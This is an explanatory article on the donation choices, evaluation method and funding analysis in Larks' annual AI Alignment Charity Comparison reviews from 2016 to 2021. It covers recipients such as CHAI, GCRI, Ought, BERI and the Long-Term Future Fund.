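# Where Larks donated: the choices in the AI Alignment Charity Comparison, 2019 to 2021

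## What were Larks' reviews, and how did they arrive at a donation?

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing great harm, including causing human extinction. In the mid-2010s a handful of small research groups worked on it, many of them funded by donations, and outside donors had no easy way to compare them. In December 2016 a donor writing as Larks posted a long comparison of these groups on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. He published a new comparison every year until 2021, in later years under the title "AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison" ("alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want). He ended each review by saying where he planned to donate his own money.

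Larks had a background in institutional investment, and in the 2018 review he apologized for gaps that he attributed partly to starting a new job at a hedge fund. He had been a summer fellow at the forerunner of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that works on the mathematical foundations of safe AI, and he had friends at most of the groups he judged. He compared his role to that of a securities analyst and to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. He admitted at the start that the comparison was imperfect in one respect, because nobody can measure how much a paper lowers the risk from AI in the way that GiveWell can count years of life or an analyst can count profits.

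### From papers to a judgement

Larks worked in much the same order each year. He gathered the papers the groups had released between one December and the next, read what he had time for, and wrote a few lines on each about what it argued, whether he believed it, and sometimes where he had stopped following the argument. He compared each group's output with its budget to get a sense of its average cost-effectiveness, and looked at its cash in hand as a rough sign of how urgently it needed more. Most groups saw a draft of their section before he posted.

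A donor wants to know what a new gift will add, which may differ from the organisation's average because the gift funds future research and the next researcher may be weaker than the last. When it assessed MIRI, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, had tried to estimate this by concentrating on papers by recent hires. Larks thought this was plausibly a mistake, drawing on stock analysis. A company can buy growth in a new line of business to hide decline in the old one, and a research institute could likewise hire productive newcomers while its founders slow down. He preferred to judge the whole organisation first and then consider the effect of extra money.

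Larks had some strict rules for crediting research. For joint papers, he gave most of the credit to the first author's institution, so in 2016 MIRI got only part of the credit for a paper whose lead author had been at the Australian National University. In 2017 he declined to count MIRI's best 2016 paper again. He also didn't count results that MIRI had posted on its research forum but not yet written up, though he conceded that counting them would make MIRI look much more productive.

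Larks used all this to reach a judgement and never calculated a score. He wrote in both 2017 and 2018 that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and had weighed output against resources subjectively. In the early years he relied heavily on a test he called replaceability, which was whether somebody with no interest in safety would have written a paper anyway. If so, a donor had achieved little by funding it.

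### What he favoured

Larks relied heavily on judgement, so his standing preferences matter. He explained them at length in sections that he reused from year to year with small changes.

Larks' most widely applied preference was for track record over promise. He thought many funders look for a brilliant person who "gets it" and back that person. He saw merit in this but worried that it sends money to good talkers and to the funder's own friends, so he put more weight on what a group had already produced. For example, when the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley, opened in 2016, Larks thought well of its founder, Stuart Russell, but gave it nothing. It had over $5 million to start with, and he doubted that more would help if it could not produce much research on that. In 2017 it was not looking for money. In 2018 he reviewed it in detail for the first time,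 liked both the quality and the volume of its work, and chose it.

He also valued technical papers above writing on strategy or policy. He argued in 2016 that a theorem can build on earlier theorems, whereas a new overview of the field tends to replace the old one. Mathematics is also hard to fake, which makes it a signal both to donors and to the mainstream AI researchers he most wanted to persuade. He expected no useful regulation until leading researchers agreed that there was a problem, and he feared that lobbying before then would set them against the whole cause. He judged policy outreach to the general public "probably negative in expectation". He had once found strategy papers helpful, but by 2018 fewer of them changed his mind, and from 2019 he added that people in the field would probably write them without special funding. He acknowledged that, as a non-expert, he found non-technical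 papers much easier to assess than the technical ones he believed to be worth more.

From 2018 he stated a mild preference for groups outside the San Francisco Bay Area. He called the area expensive and dysfunctional, and thought other funders favoured it too much. Even so, he first chose CHAI, which is in Berkeley, in the same review where he first stated this preference.

Larks also made exceptions to his preference for technical work. He picked the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small group that studies several kinds of catastrophe, in each of his first three reviews, although it produced mainly strategy papers. GCRI appealed to him because it was cheap: it spent about $117,000 in 2017, a sum he called "shockingly low considering their productivity", while MIRI spent roughly $1.9 million. Enough output per dollar could therefore outweigh these preferences.

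### Objections, and Alex Flint's reply

Larks agreed that such a method puts new groups at a disadvantage, since they have no record to show, but he defended it. He wrote that the newer an organisation is, the more of its money should come from people who know it closely. Outsiders like him can donate later, when there is public work to judge. Start-ups raise money in the same way, first from backers who know the founders and eventually on the stock market. He added in 2016 that many new groups began with enough money to run for a few years, which should be long enough to produce something.

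That is a good answer for a group like CHAI, which had rich backers from the first day, but a weaker one for a group that never finds any. A commenter on the first review, who had ties to two university institutes in the field, made this point about GCRI. The commenter said it was badly placed to win large grants, and so had never had the chance to show what it could do with a proper budget. The analogy with start-ups also only works if the insiders have money, and the friends of an unknown researcher often do not. Larks seems to have seen this problem himself. From 2019 he gave to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), partly because it could reach small projects that he could not. The LTFF is an EA fund that makes many small grants, largely for AI safety.

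Alex Flint, who had helped check drafts of the first two reviews, wrote the fullest response to Larks' method in an essay on the 2020 review. He admired the work, and admired even more that Larks drew conclusions from it. He agreed with most of what Larks had written about policy and strategy papers. But he thought everything depended on which papers have what he called depth, meaning that they really advance our understanding of how to build beneficial AI, and that neither he nor Larks could judge this quickly. He doubted that anyone could say with confidence which papers from 2012 had done so, even in hindsight.

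Flint disagreed more sharply with what Larks called the research flywheel, in which researchers attract new people to the field by finding interesting problems, then attract more through the prestige of solving some of them, and the cycle repeats. Flint called this "completely wrong". He argued that more papers and researchers create more noise, and that most people cannot do deep work amid noise, just as adding programmers and code to a large software project usually makes it harder to do anything good with it. He accepted that the field had to grow but wanted it to grow slowly, as a by-product of deep work.

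Linda Linsefors, a co-founder of AI Safety Support, a group that helps newcomers enter the field, replied that the noise was less of a problem than Flint feared. Someone at MIRI had told her that he essentially did not read other people's work. In her view, the pressure to publish constantly is what keeps academics from deep work. Flint then narrowed his claim, saying he was happy to help any individual who wanted to work on safety but objected to drawing people in through prestige and other incentives.

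The thread was gentler about scepticism of strategy papers. One commenter argued that strategy research gives a view of the whole field that is hard to get while exploring one corner of it. Flint replied that he also thought it was important, and that a few early pieces had been extremely useful, but that it was so hard to do well that most of what he read taught him little. His view is close to Larks' own, and it supports judging strategy papers individually more than marking them all down.

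The disagreement about the flywheel matters more for the donations, because part of CHAI's appeal for Larks was its contact with mainstream AI researchers. If Flint is right about prestige, that contact is worth less than Larks thought, and some of it may do harm, though neither man had data on this.

### The coded endings

Larks ended the reviews with the donation decision, encoded in rot13, a simple cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying rot13 again decodes the text. The 2016 ending begins "Qbangr gb obgu", which decodes to "Donate to both".

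The cipher keeps readers from seeing the answer by accident, though anyone can decode it in seconds with a free tool. Larks wanted readers to form their own view first, and in later years he "strongly" recommended that they do so. One reason was that he did not want the field's health to depend on one person's judgement. In 2017 he noted that Nick Beckstead, whom he thought highly of, was both an officer at Open Philanthropy and the manager of the LTFF, and so was probably the field's most important source of money. A review that told everybody where to give would have created the same problem on a smaller scale. From 2018 on, the cipher also covered most of the reasoning that compared groups directly, so a reader who never decoded the ending missed much of the argument.

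### The choices from 2016 to 2018

The first ending, once decoded, shows that Larks divided the money between MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, with more going to MIRI, and made a smaller gift to GCRI. He was more confident that FHI's work would prove useful, because AI might well be developed in a way that made MIRI's mathematics irrelevant, but he believed nobody else would do that work if MIRI stopped. MIRI also contributed to three of the five papers he rated most valuable that year. One of them, *Logical Induction*, assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements using an imaginary market in which traders bet on them. A reader asked in the comments why he split his gift, when a small donor could give everything to the best group. He gave no reason in the ending, and he kept splitting his donations until 2021.

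In 2017 Larks planned "significant donations" to MIRI and GCRI and a much smaller one to AI Impacts, a tiny group that studies when advanced AI might arrive. FHI had dropped out because it had asked him not to include it.

The 2018 review is the starting point for Larks' later choices because in it he stopped supporting MIRI. He wrote that he had given to MIRI for many years but could not do so "in good faith" after it decided to keep most of its research private. He considered FHI again but did not choose it, partly because donors there had to fund a researcher's whole contract in advance, which raised the effective price. He planned to give to CHAI and, once more, to GCRI, which he thought had produced perhaps as much as its Cambridge counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), on a far smaller budget.

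He also announced that he would start giving money to individual researchers for useful work they had already done, with no application form and no conditions. This takes his preference for track record about as far as it can go. In the same ending, he declined to give through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that was then making research grants, because he preferred to evaluate recipients himself "rather than outsourcing this decision". Three years later he chose only the LTFF, whose managers decide who finally receives the money.

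### Intentions and gifts

In all six endings, Larks writes about donating in the future. He "will be donating" or "intends" to; in 2019 he wrote of one group that "I think I plan to make a donation", and in 2020 he wrote that he would "probably" give to another. He never named a sum. At most he used a word such as "significant", "smaller" or "some", so readers can't tell from the endings how he divided his money.

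Larks also didn't open his reviews by accounting for the previous year's gifts, though he confirmed some of them in passing. In 2018 he mentioned many years of giving to MIRI, which covers the first two reviews. He also wrote that year that he would give to GCRI "again", so he had given to it at least once before. He used the same word for CHAI in 2019 and for the LTFF in 2020. The endings of the reviews don't confirm the gifts he planned to FHI in 2016 or to AI Impacts in 2017.

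The payments to individual researchers are the least certain to have been made. Larks did not return to the plan in the conclusions of his later reviews, and in 2020 he wrote that it is hard in practice for individual donors to fund individual researchers. He may have learned this by trying, or he may never have tried. His choices are good evidence of what he thought at the end of each year, but only fair evidence of where the money went.

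### The end of the series

The reviews became too much work for Larks to do alone. He shared his draft with six organisations in 2016 and at least 22 in 2021. In the 2021 review, he wrote that he was spending more time collecting scattered information and less on analysis. He advertised for a research assistant to email organisations, search their websites and fill in the spreadsheet, and hoped somebody might fund the post.

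Larks published no further reviews. His next posts on LessWrong, a sister forum where he had cross-posted the reviews, were on other subjects, including a plan to put all the leading AI companies on a single schedule for training and testing their models.

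## Which organisations did Larks choose in 2019, 2020 and 2021?

Larks named four recipients in 2019, three in 2020 and one in 2021. They included Ought, a San Francisco non-profit that studied how to break reasoning into small steps that machines can help with, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which pays for staff and services that university research groups struggle to get through their universities. The quoted words in the table come from the decoded endings.

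| Year | Recipients | Strength of wording | Considered but passed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CHAI, GCRI, Ought, LTFF | CHAI: "intend to donate"; GCRI: "still intend to make a donation"; Ought: "I think I plan to make a donation"; LTFF: "actually plan to donate some money" | MIRI, FHI, CSER, AI Impacts, AI Safety Camp, DeepMind, OpenAI |
| 2020 | CHAI, BERI, LTFF | CHAI: "intend to make a significant donation"; BERI: "will probably be donating"; LTFF: "will be donating to them again" | MIRI, FHI, CSER, DeepMind, OpenAI |
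| 2021 | LTFF | Sole recipient | BERI, the probable second choice |

### 2019: CHAI, Ought, GCRI and a first gift to the fund

Larks chose CHAI again because he liked its output and thought it was probably good at dealing with mainstream machine learning researchers. He called two of its papers from that year excellent. In one, Rohin Shah and colleagues asked whether a machine can work out what people want by watching them, even though they make mistakes. Earlier theorists had argued that this is impossible in general, since any behaviour fits any set of values if you can assume any mistakes you like. Shah's team assumed that people act nearly optimally, and their program then did a decent job in small simulated worlds. In the other paper, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to keep an agent from doing irreversible damage by making it also consider a set of randomly generated goals, since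 the damage would probably harm at least one of them. Larks admitted that he did not really understand why either method worked as well as it did, so he was relying on impressions to judge the kind of research he valued most.

Larks had reservations about CHAI because it had a lot of cash and a considerable part of its work was on near-term problems, which he generally thought had little to do with human extinction. He gave anyway because donors had few other ways to fund technical safety research, and he used the same argument for Ought.

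Ought was testing an idea from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, that people might be able to supervise very capable machines by splitting each hard question into pieces small enough to check. Ought first asked many people to answer separate fragments of a question, then moved to the easier task of evaluating existing answers. Larks thought, as a non-expert, that the first attempt had gone worse than hoped, partly because the questions split into far too many pieces. He did not hold this against Ought, arguing that if Christiano was wrong, it would be useful to find out sooner.

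This is hard to reconcile with his preference for a track record. Ought had existed only since 2018, and the research he listed for it in 2019 was a paper outlining three possible projects and a list of lists of open problems. By his own analogy with start-ups, it should still have been funded by people who knew it well. He also wrote about it more hesitantly than about any other choice that year.

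Ought and CHAI were in the Bay Area, which Larks mildly preferred to avoid. When a commenter on the 2021 review questioned this preference, Larks replied that direct evidence about a group like CHAI almost entirely outweighs any guess based on its location. He thought he had supported Bay Area groups more than others, though he hadn't checked.

GCRI was supposed to grow in 2019 and took on a second full-time employee, but its output fell. GCRI attributed this to the timing of some forthcoming pieces and a new emphasis on quality over quantity. Larks listed three publications. One compared AI with other global risks, one introduced the analysis of catastrophes, and one assessed the use of nuclear explosives against asteroids. He had first chosen GCRI because it produced so much on so little money, so the fall in output removed his main reason for giving. He decided to donate once more in case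 the timing really was the cause, and wrote that he "definitely would want to see more next year".

Larks called the gift to the LTFF "a major difference from previous years". He had been sceptical of the fund when its manager also had access to Open Philanthropy's much larger budget and it made infrequent grants, mostly to big organisations that donors could evaluate themselves. By 2019 it had four managers, and many of its grants went to projects that an individual donor could not have reached. Larks particularly admired the long public explanations that one manager, Oliver Habryka, wrote for his grants, though Larks did not agree with all of them. He was most excited about grants for individual research, events and online platforms, and was "somewhat sceptical" of paying people to improve their skills.

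Larks thought that CSER's research was "just not focused enough" to justify a donation for work on AI risk. Its publications that year support this view, since they included papers on a new way to make animal feed, on debt after Japan's 2011 earthquake and on climate diplomacy. He viewed AI Impacts more favourably, as it had done some nice small projects cheaply. Its founder, Katja Grace, had told him that most of the year's work was still unpublished, and he wanted to see the results of the large projects before giving. He would also have considered the AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-run programme in which newcomers try to produce publishable research, if he had known more about its finances.

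### 2020: CHAI, BERI and the fund

Larks planned a "significant" donation to CHAI in 2020. He thought that, of the places doing first-class technical research, CHAI "could most credibly benefit from more funding". He cited a count by the researchers Riedel and Deibel, in which CHAI had the second most citations for technical AI safety from 2016 to 2020. This gives his view some support, though citations measure attention, which an academic group is well placed to get.

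His main worry was that Rohin Shah was leaving. Besides his own research, Shah had run the *AI Alignment Newsletter*, which summarised new work in the field and which Larks said he could not praise highly enough. Shah had finished his doctorate and was going to DeepMind. Larks thought this was unfortunate for CHAI but probably fortunate for the world. He also worried that academic groups get "distracted", which was much the same as his complaint about near-term work the year before. (Anybody who wanted to follow his example with a credit card had to telephone the university's gift office, because CHAI's donation page was broken.)

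BERI appealed to Larks because it might help with the second problem. University groups have status and connections to mainstream research, but their universities can make it hard to hire an engineer or an assistant. BERI pays for such help directly. Larks thought this could boost academic research considerably while keeping it focused on existential risk, which an ordinary grant might not do. In 2019 BERI was not seeking money from the public, and it spent part of the year distributing grants for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. By the 2020 review it had stopped making grants, added six trial partnerships to its work with FHI, CSER and CHAI, and begun asking for donations.

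Larks said only that he would "probably" give to BERI, because it was "something of a one-man operation". He knew its founder, Andrew Critch, well, but knew very little about Sawyer Bernath, who had taken over. BERI's contribution was also hard to measure by his method of judging groups by their publications, because it mainly helps other people write papers and does not insist on credit for them. He was backing BERI because he found its strategy convincing.

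One commenter on the 2020 review went further and argued that BERI was the only real way to increase funding for safety researchers at top universities. The commenter suggested that direct donations might merely replace money from elsewhere or come with limits on how a group could spend them. A CSER employee agreed that BERI was a good choice but pointed out that FHI, CHAI and CSER always accept donations. That doesn't address the worry about replacement. BERI has a version of the same problem. Larks guessed in 2021 that earmarking a small donation to BERI for one group would change nothing, since BERI could shift its other money to compensate.

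Larks now thought that CSER's productivity and focus had "significantly improved". CSER had hired several people, including Jess Whittlestone, who he thought had produced some of the best work at her previous institute. He did not plan to donate directly to CSER and gave no reason, but he noted that donations to BERI would support CSER indirectly.

### The complaint about large organisations

Larks said he would give to the LTFF again, since he knew of no other practical way for small donors to fund small projects. But he wished it would stop making grants to organisations "large enough to run their own fundraising campaigns", because donors can evaluate those themselves.

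He had already raised this in 2019, when by his informal count over a quarter of the money went to major organisations. The largest intended recipient that year was the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. The managers recommended $300,000 for it, just over a fifth of their total, but the fund paid only half because a private donor covered the rest. In September 2020 the managers wrote that they wanted to keep focusing on small projects and individuals, but Larks found that the share for large organisations had risen to over a third, though he granted that some of these organisations were fairly small.

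Larks described such grants as a mild "tax" on donors, who give to the fund to support projects they could not find alone but see part of their money go to groups they might have rejected. In 2020, for example, the fund granted $100,000 to MIRI, about 7% of the year's total, while Larks declined to support MIRI for the third year running.

Larks acknowledged the managers' reasonable defence that they thought these organisations were a good use of the money. A donor who trusts them to pick an unknown student should perhaps also trust them to pick a well-known institute. The complaint is strongest for someone like Larks, who had already studied the large organisations in detail and wanted the fund mainly to reach other recipients.

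### The groups missing from the 2020 ending

Larks discussed GCRI, Ought, AI Impacts and the AI Safety Camp at the end of the 2019 comparison but mentioned none of them at the end of the 2020 one. He left out Ought because it was not looking for donations from the general public in 2020. He had also become less hopeful about its experiments. Ought had tried to check opinions about film reviews by breaking the arguments into small steps, and he wrote that the reported results did "not look that encouraging to me".

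Larks gave no reason for dropping GCRI. It was still asking for donations, and he listed four of its papers, up from three the year before. He labelled two of the four as near-term AI. He neither praised nor criticised the amount of work, and did not say whether it met his earlier request for "more".

The other two, AI Impacts and the AI Safety Camp, had partly met his conditions. AI Impacts had published an extensive study of sudden jumps in the history of technology, which he found pleasant to read and interesting. It was probably the kind of large project he had been waiting for. The AI Safety Camp had given him its finances, which showed that it had spent about $11,000 in 2020, and was considering whether to become more professional, depending on donations. Larks did not say what either group still lacked, though they might reasonably have expected him to, so readers cannot follow his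 reasoning from one year to the next.

### 2021: the fund alone

In 2021 Larks chose only the LTFF. He had reviewed its recent grants and liked most of them. He also had a new kind of evidence from asking each organisation he contacted which other organisation it would be most excited to see funded. The most common answer was the LTFF, and "no other organisation came close". The second most common, far behind, was to fund something that seemed underfunded.

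Larks pointed out that the question favours well-known groups, and that some respondents may have hoped for grants from the fund. He did not think the second problem was serious, because any one group could expect only a small share of extra donations. Some organisations also declined to name anybody. Another reason for caution is that naming a fund is polite, since it offends no rival. Still, the respondents knew the field well, and such a lopsided result probably partly reflects the fund's reputation.

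BERI was probably the second choice. Larks again called it potentially "pretty attractive", and by then it had five main partnerships and ten trial ones. He explained that BERI gives its partners more or less whatever they ask for and would be unlikely to refuse anything legal. It uses its judgement in choosing which groups to work with, so a donor who dislikes those groups should give elsewhere.

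His view of the earlier candidates had also changed. CHAI still produced a lot of work, but it now had enough money for several years. CSER had lost some of its recent improvement because Whittlestone was leaving after about a year. Larks and another reviewer, Nuño Sempere, also both had the impression that many CSER researchers were not really focused on the long-term future. GCRI was writing about sustainability, environmental ethics and the place of animals in AI ethics, topics further from the technical work Larks most wanted to fund.

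Ought was accepting donations again and was building Elicit, an automated research assistant for tasks such as reviewing literature. Larks described the tool without giving a verdict. One of Ought's founders then explained in the comments how Elicit related to alignment. It was a test of whether developers can build powerful systems out of small steps that people can check, which may be safer than training a system only on its final results. The founder also hoped it would make AI more useful for research and policy, where good answers are hard to measure. Larks had supported the same idea in 2019, when Ought tested it with human volunteers instead of language models, but the founder's comment came after Larks had made his choice.

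### The move to delegated giving

In 2018 Larks declined to outsource his decision, but in 2019 one of his four choices was a fund. In 2020 two of his three choices, the LTFF and BERI, existed mainly to support other people's work, and in 2021 he chose only the LTFF. He never said how much each recipient got, so this compares only the number of recipients.

The LTFF appealed to Larks partly because it could do things he had wanted to do but couldn't, such as support PhD students. At the end of the 2019 comparison, he wished for more grants to these students and said he knew of few practical ways for individual donors to support them. The LTFF's largest grant in 2020 was $150,000 for the PhD of Richard Ngo, who had worked on safety at DeepMind. In 2021 it gave two other PhD students $250,000 each.

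Larks had warned about the drawbacks of delegation in the review where he first chose the fund. He joked that donors who find it too hard to evaluate organisations can leave this to somebody else, and then need only solve the "Organisation Evaluator Organisation Evaluation Problem". He pointed to a map by the researcher Issa Rice showing chains of delegated funding up to six links long. He admitted that the map was misleading, because most of the organisations on it pass on only a small part of their money, but he thought it was fair to worry about too many intermediaries, which at least reduce the donor's control. He considered this a weak argument against delegating, and he did not repeat the warning in 2021.

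How much control a donor loses depends on where the money ends up. When the LTFF funds a student, the donation passes through one organisation. But in 2021 the fund also gave $250,000, about 5% of its grants that year, to BERI, which spends its money on helping university groups. A donation to the fund could therefore pass through two organisations before paying for an assistant at CHAI, which Larks had supported directly a year earlier.

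## How did available funding and runway affect the choices?

Larks asked organisations each year how much money they had and how much they planned to spend. From the answers he estimated each one's runway, meaning how long it could operate on the money it already had:

runway in years = cash and pledged grants ÷ next year's budget

At the end of 2021, BERI had about $2.4 million and planned to spend about $2.0 million in 2022, so it had about 1.2 years of runway.

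Larks used the result as "something of a measure of urgency", since a group with six months of money needs donors sooner than one with five years. He called the calculation "very naïve" and said the figures were only suggestive. His 2018 formula first subtracted any funding already committed for the year from the budget, but he dropped that step in 2019.

### How much was too much?

In 2018 Larks was sceptical of organisations that asked for donations because they wanted more than a year of runway. From 2019 he raised the limit to about 18 months. He reasoned that a group with a year's money in December would have that plus whatever it raised that winter, which left a margin of safety before the next round of fundraising. He also now accepted that a charity has more reason to worry about running out of money than a company with a product to sell. He didn't say what had changed his mind.

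Larks disliked larger reserves because the money could be paying for research now, at that charity or another, and future donors can pay for future work. He also thought that a group with years of money is more likely to "go rogue" because it no longer has to convince donors of its value. In 2018 he extended the argument to a charity that wants more runway than its donors think it needs and cuts its activities to make its money last. With a smaller budget it would need smaller reserves, so donors would give even less, and this would continue until the budget reached zero and other groups had the money. Larks saw this as an advantage because those groups would turn donations into research faster.

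Seth Baum, who co-founded GCRI, objected in the comments on the 2019 review, worrying that short runways would drive away senior people, who often have families, mortgages and better-paid options, because even excellent work doesn't guarantee future donations. Another commenter argued that groups with little money have to look impressive quickly, and are less likely to survive if they refuse. This second point is a problem for Larks, who judged groups mainly on the papers they had released in the past twelve months. A group with a year of money and a review every December has a good reason to publish something soon, even if other work would be more useful.

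### The figures

Each cell below gives cash and pledged funding, then the next year's budget, then the runway as Larks reported it. Some of the reported runways differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded amounts.

| Organisation | 2019 review | 2020 review | 2021 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $4.65m; $2.15m; 2.2 years (chosen) | $3.89m; $2.2m; 1.8 years (chosen) | $11m; $1.75m; 6.2 years |
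| GCRI | $310,000; $250,000; 1.2 years (chosen) | $600,000; $400,000; 1.5 years | $600,000; $350,000; 1.7 years |
| Ought | $1.8m; $2.5m; 0.7 years (chosen) | $3.1m; $1.4m; 2.2 years | $3.8m; $2.0m; 1.9 years |
| BERI | Not given | $2.4m; $2.5m; 1 year (chosen) | $2.4m; $2.0m; 1.2 years |
| MIRI | $9.35m; $6.8m; 1.4 years | $13.38m; $6.5m; 2.1 years | $30m; $6m; 5.2 years |

The formula depends heavily on what an organisation says it will spend. BERI had the same amount of money in 2020 and 2021, and its runway grew only because it planned a smaller budget. Ought's runway in 2019 was only 0.7 years because it planned to spend $2.5 million in 2020. Ought hired more slowly than planned, ended its experiments with human participants and spent about $1.2 million. At that rate, the $1.8 million it had in 2019 would have lasted 18 months, which was Larks' own limit. Larks couldn't have known this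 when he chose Ought.

The pandemic reduced CHAI's spending and increased MIRI's. CHAI planned to spend about $2.2 million in 2021 but spent only $1.25 million. MIRI went over its budget in 2020, partly because it paid for places outside Berkeley where researchers could live and work together during quarantine.

Larks gave no runway figure for some university groups. The Global Priorities Institute, a research group at Oxford, told him that runway meant little there because it has to fund each employee several years in advance. CSER was in a similar position, with grants ending at different times up to mid-2024.

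### Did runway decide anything?

Larks never seems to have chosen a group for its runway alone, and he rejected one over its runway only when its reserves were very large, if at all. In 2019 he chose both CHAI and Ought, which had the longest and shortest runways he calculated, though he admitted that CHAI's cash "might reduce the urgency of funding somewhat". He chose CHAI again in 2020, when its runway of 1.8 years was still over his limit.

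A short runway wasn't enough for Larks to choose a group. AI Impacts had less than a year of runway in all three reviews, and Larks didn't choose it in any of them. In 2021 AI Safety Support had about $440,000 and planned to spend $650,000, which gave it 0.7 years of runway, but Larks didn't mention it in his conclusion.

AI Safety Support and AI Impacts were less desperate than they looked. AI Safety Support had spent only $170,000 in 2021 and could have continued at that level for about two and a half years. AI Impacts had 0.5 years of runway in 2021 because it planned to spend $650,000, after spending $240,000 the year before. Both were short of money for growth, so a donor who doubted their plans to grow had no urgent reason to give. Larks' formula uses planned spending, so it doesn't distinguish a group that wants to expand from one that is about to close.

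Very large reserves may have mattered more. In the 2021 ending, Larks wrote that many of the organisations doing the best research were companies or "already have strong financing for their current plans". CHAI fits the second description better than almost any other group he reviewed. Open Philanthropy had granted it $12 million that year, nearly seven times its budget for 2022. Larks listed this grant elsewhere in the review, but he never gave it as his reason for leaving CHAI out, and the ending doesn't mention CHAI. The connection is therefore an inference, but a fairly strong one, because he had chosen CHAI three years in a row and still thought well of its research, and the most obvious change was in how much money it had.

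### The work that small donors could not fund

Runway indicates how soon an organisation needs money, while room for more funding is how much extra money it could use well. A group can have a short runway but no good ideas for expansion, or a rich parent company that already pays for everything.

In 2019 Larks wrote that DeepMind and OpenAI did excellent work but that small donors had no viable way to support it. Google owned DeepMind, and Microsoft was investing a billion dollars in OpenAI. In 2020 he said that a growing amount of the best work was happening in places unlikely to benefit from extra donations, and he included FHI among them. In 2021 he added Anthropic, which former members of OpenAI's safety team had just founded. He was pleased that these teams were productive and recommended several of them as places to work, but he could not help them as a donor.

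Several non-profits were also well funded by 2021. Redwood Research, which tries out safety ideas on working AI systems, had suggested that more money wouldn't increase its output much. The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded that year, wasn't looking for donations. MIRI had received large gifts of cryptocurrency and didn't hold a fundraiser.

Large funders accounted for much of the change. Larks estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $68.5 million on AI in 2021, up from about $19 million in 2020. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, spent about $13.8 million on AI in 2021. Larks' estimates include part of the value of grants that were only partly about AI.

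The Open Philanthropy total makes the field look better funded than it was. About $47 million of it went to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that worked mainly on near-term questions about AI. After that grant and CHAI's $12 million, less than $10 million remained for everyone else. This was far more than an ordinary donor could give, but not enough to fill every funding gap.

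Open Philanthropy had also left some of the funding gaps on purpose. In 2019 and 2020 Larks complained that in some cases it would cover only 50% or 60% of what a charity needed. He argued that this at best made the charity spend money on finding other donors, who then had to spend time on research, and at worst left good projects unfunded. A small donor who filled such a gap was paying for work that a much richer funder had already judged worthwhile, so the gap was weak evidence that the work was neglected.

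### Did the LTFF need the money?

As part of his case for the LTFF, Larks wrote in 2019 that its access to small projects was especially valuable because many of the best large organisations were in a strong financial position. But he published no runway for the LTFF in any of the three reviews, so readers can't apply his usual runway test to the only recipient he chose in 2021.

The other evidence is mixed. In 2020 Oliver Habryka planned to step back from some of his work for the fund because he thought the remaining opportunities had become less valuable. In 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the LTFF $2.1 million, its largest donation of the year, while the LTFF made grants of about $5 million. However, the managers let Larks see the applications they had narrowly rejected in May 2021, and he found some decent projects that he would have been happy to fund. These applications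 are better evidence than a runway because they show what more money might have funded, but only Larks and the managers could see them.

Larks went further in the ending and said he wanted the LTFF to be "sufficiently over-funded" that skilled people could confidently make a career out of its grants. This is very close to Baum's argument from two years earlier. Larks thought an organisation with too much money was a risk, but independent researchers needed a funder they could rely on. The two views are compatible if the fund's managers stay careful when it has plenty of money, which Larks worried organisations with large reserves might not do.

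### The dispute over whether the field was short of money

The same question came up under the 2020 review. One reader counted only four organisations out of 17 that were publicly asking for donations: GCRI, AI Impacts, BERI and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems. The reader concluded that AI safety did not seem very short of funding. Open Philanthropy's suggestions for small donors that year included nothing on AI, which is consistent with that conclusion.

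The head of EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, replied that the LTFF was looking for money too. The CSER employee's reminder that university groups always accept donations was also evidence against the tally. Someone at the Future of Life Institute disagreed most strongly, calling the idea that the field had enough money "incorrect and potentially dangerous". The commenter said the institute was "very resource-constrained", especially in policy work that required technical knowledge. The US Congress had just told the government's standards agency to develop a framework for assessing risks from AI, and the institute wanted to connect researchers with that effort.

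Everyone who disagreed worked for an organisation that could have received the donations, so some caution is reasonable. But the reader had counted the groups asking for money, which is a weak guide to how many could use more. MIRI had no formal fundraiser in 2020 but still welcomed gifts, and FHI contacted Larks after he published to say the same. Larks himself was between the two sides, since he thought money was plentiful at the top of the field but small projects still struggled to get it.

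### After the FTX collapse

In the 2021 review, Larks expected still more money. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was setting up a foundation under Nick Beckstead, the former LTFF manager, and Larks predicted "large and thoughtful grants". The foundation's Future Fund promised more than $100 million in 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

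The LTFF was openly short of money by 2023. Open Philanthropy offered to give it two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Larks had called matching schemes for a single charity "somewhat dishonest", but this one at least confirmed that the fund could use more money. He had hoped that researchers could build careers on the fund's grants, but the level of funding this depended on lasted less than a year after he wrote.

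Ought moved away from donations altogether. In 2023 it turned Elicit into a separate public-benefit company, which raised $9 million from investors and another $22 million in 2025.

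## Why did missing disclosure rule out MIRI but not the Long-Term Future Fund?

Larks judged organisations mainly by what they published, so MIRI, one of his favourites, became hard to judge when it nearly stopped publishing. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Larks had thought that MIRI's secret work would mostly add to its existing research. Instead, nearly everything would be private, and he found that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year apart from a few pieces, mostly blog posts.

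### Paying for work that nobody can see

Larks accepted that MIRI could have good reasons for not disclosing its research. Safety research may also help somebody build a more powerful and dangerous system. If researchers have to publish to get funding, they may release such findings too early or avoid risky subjects. He added that if saving the world required secret research, somebody would have to do it, and it wasn't clear that anyone was much better placed than MIRI.

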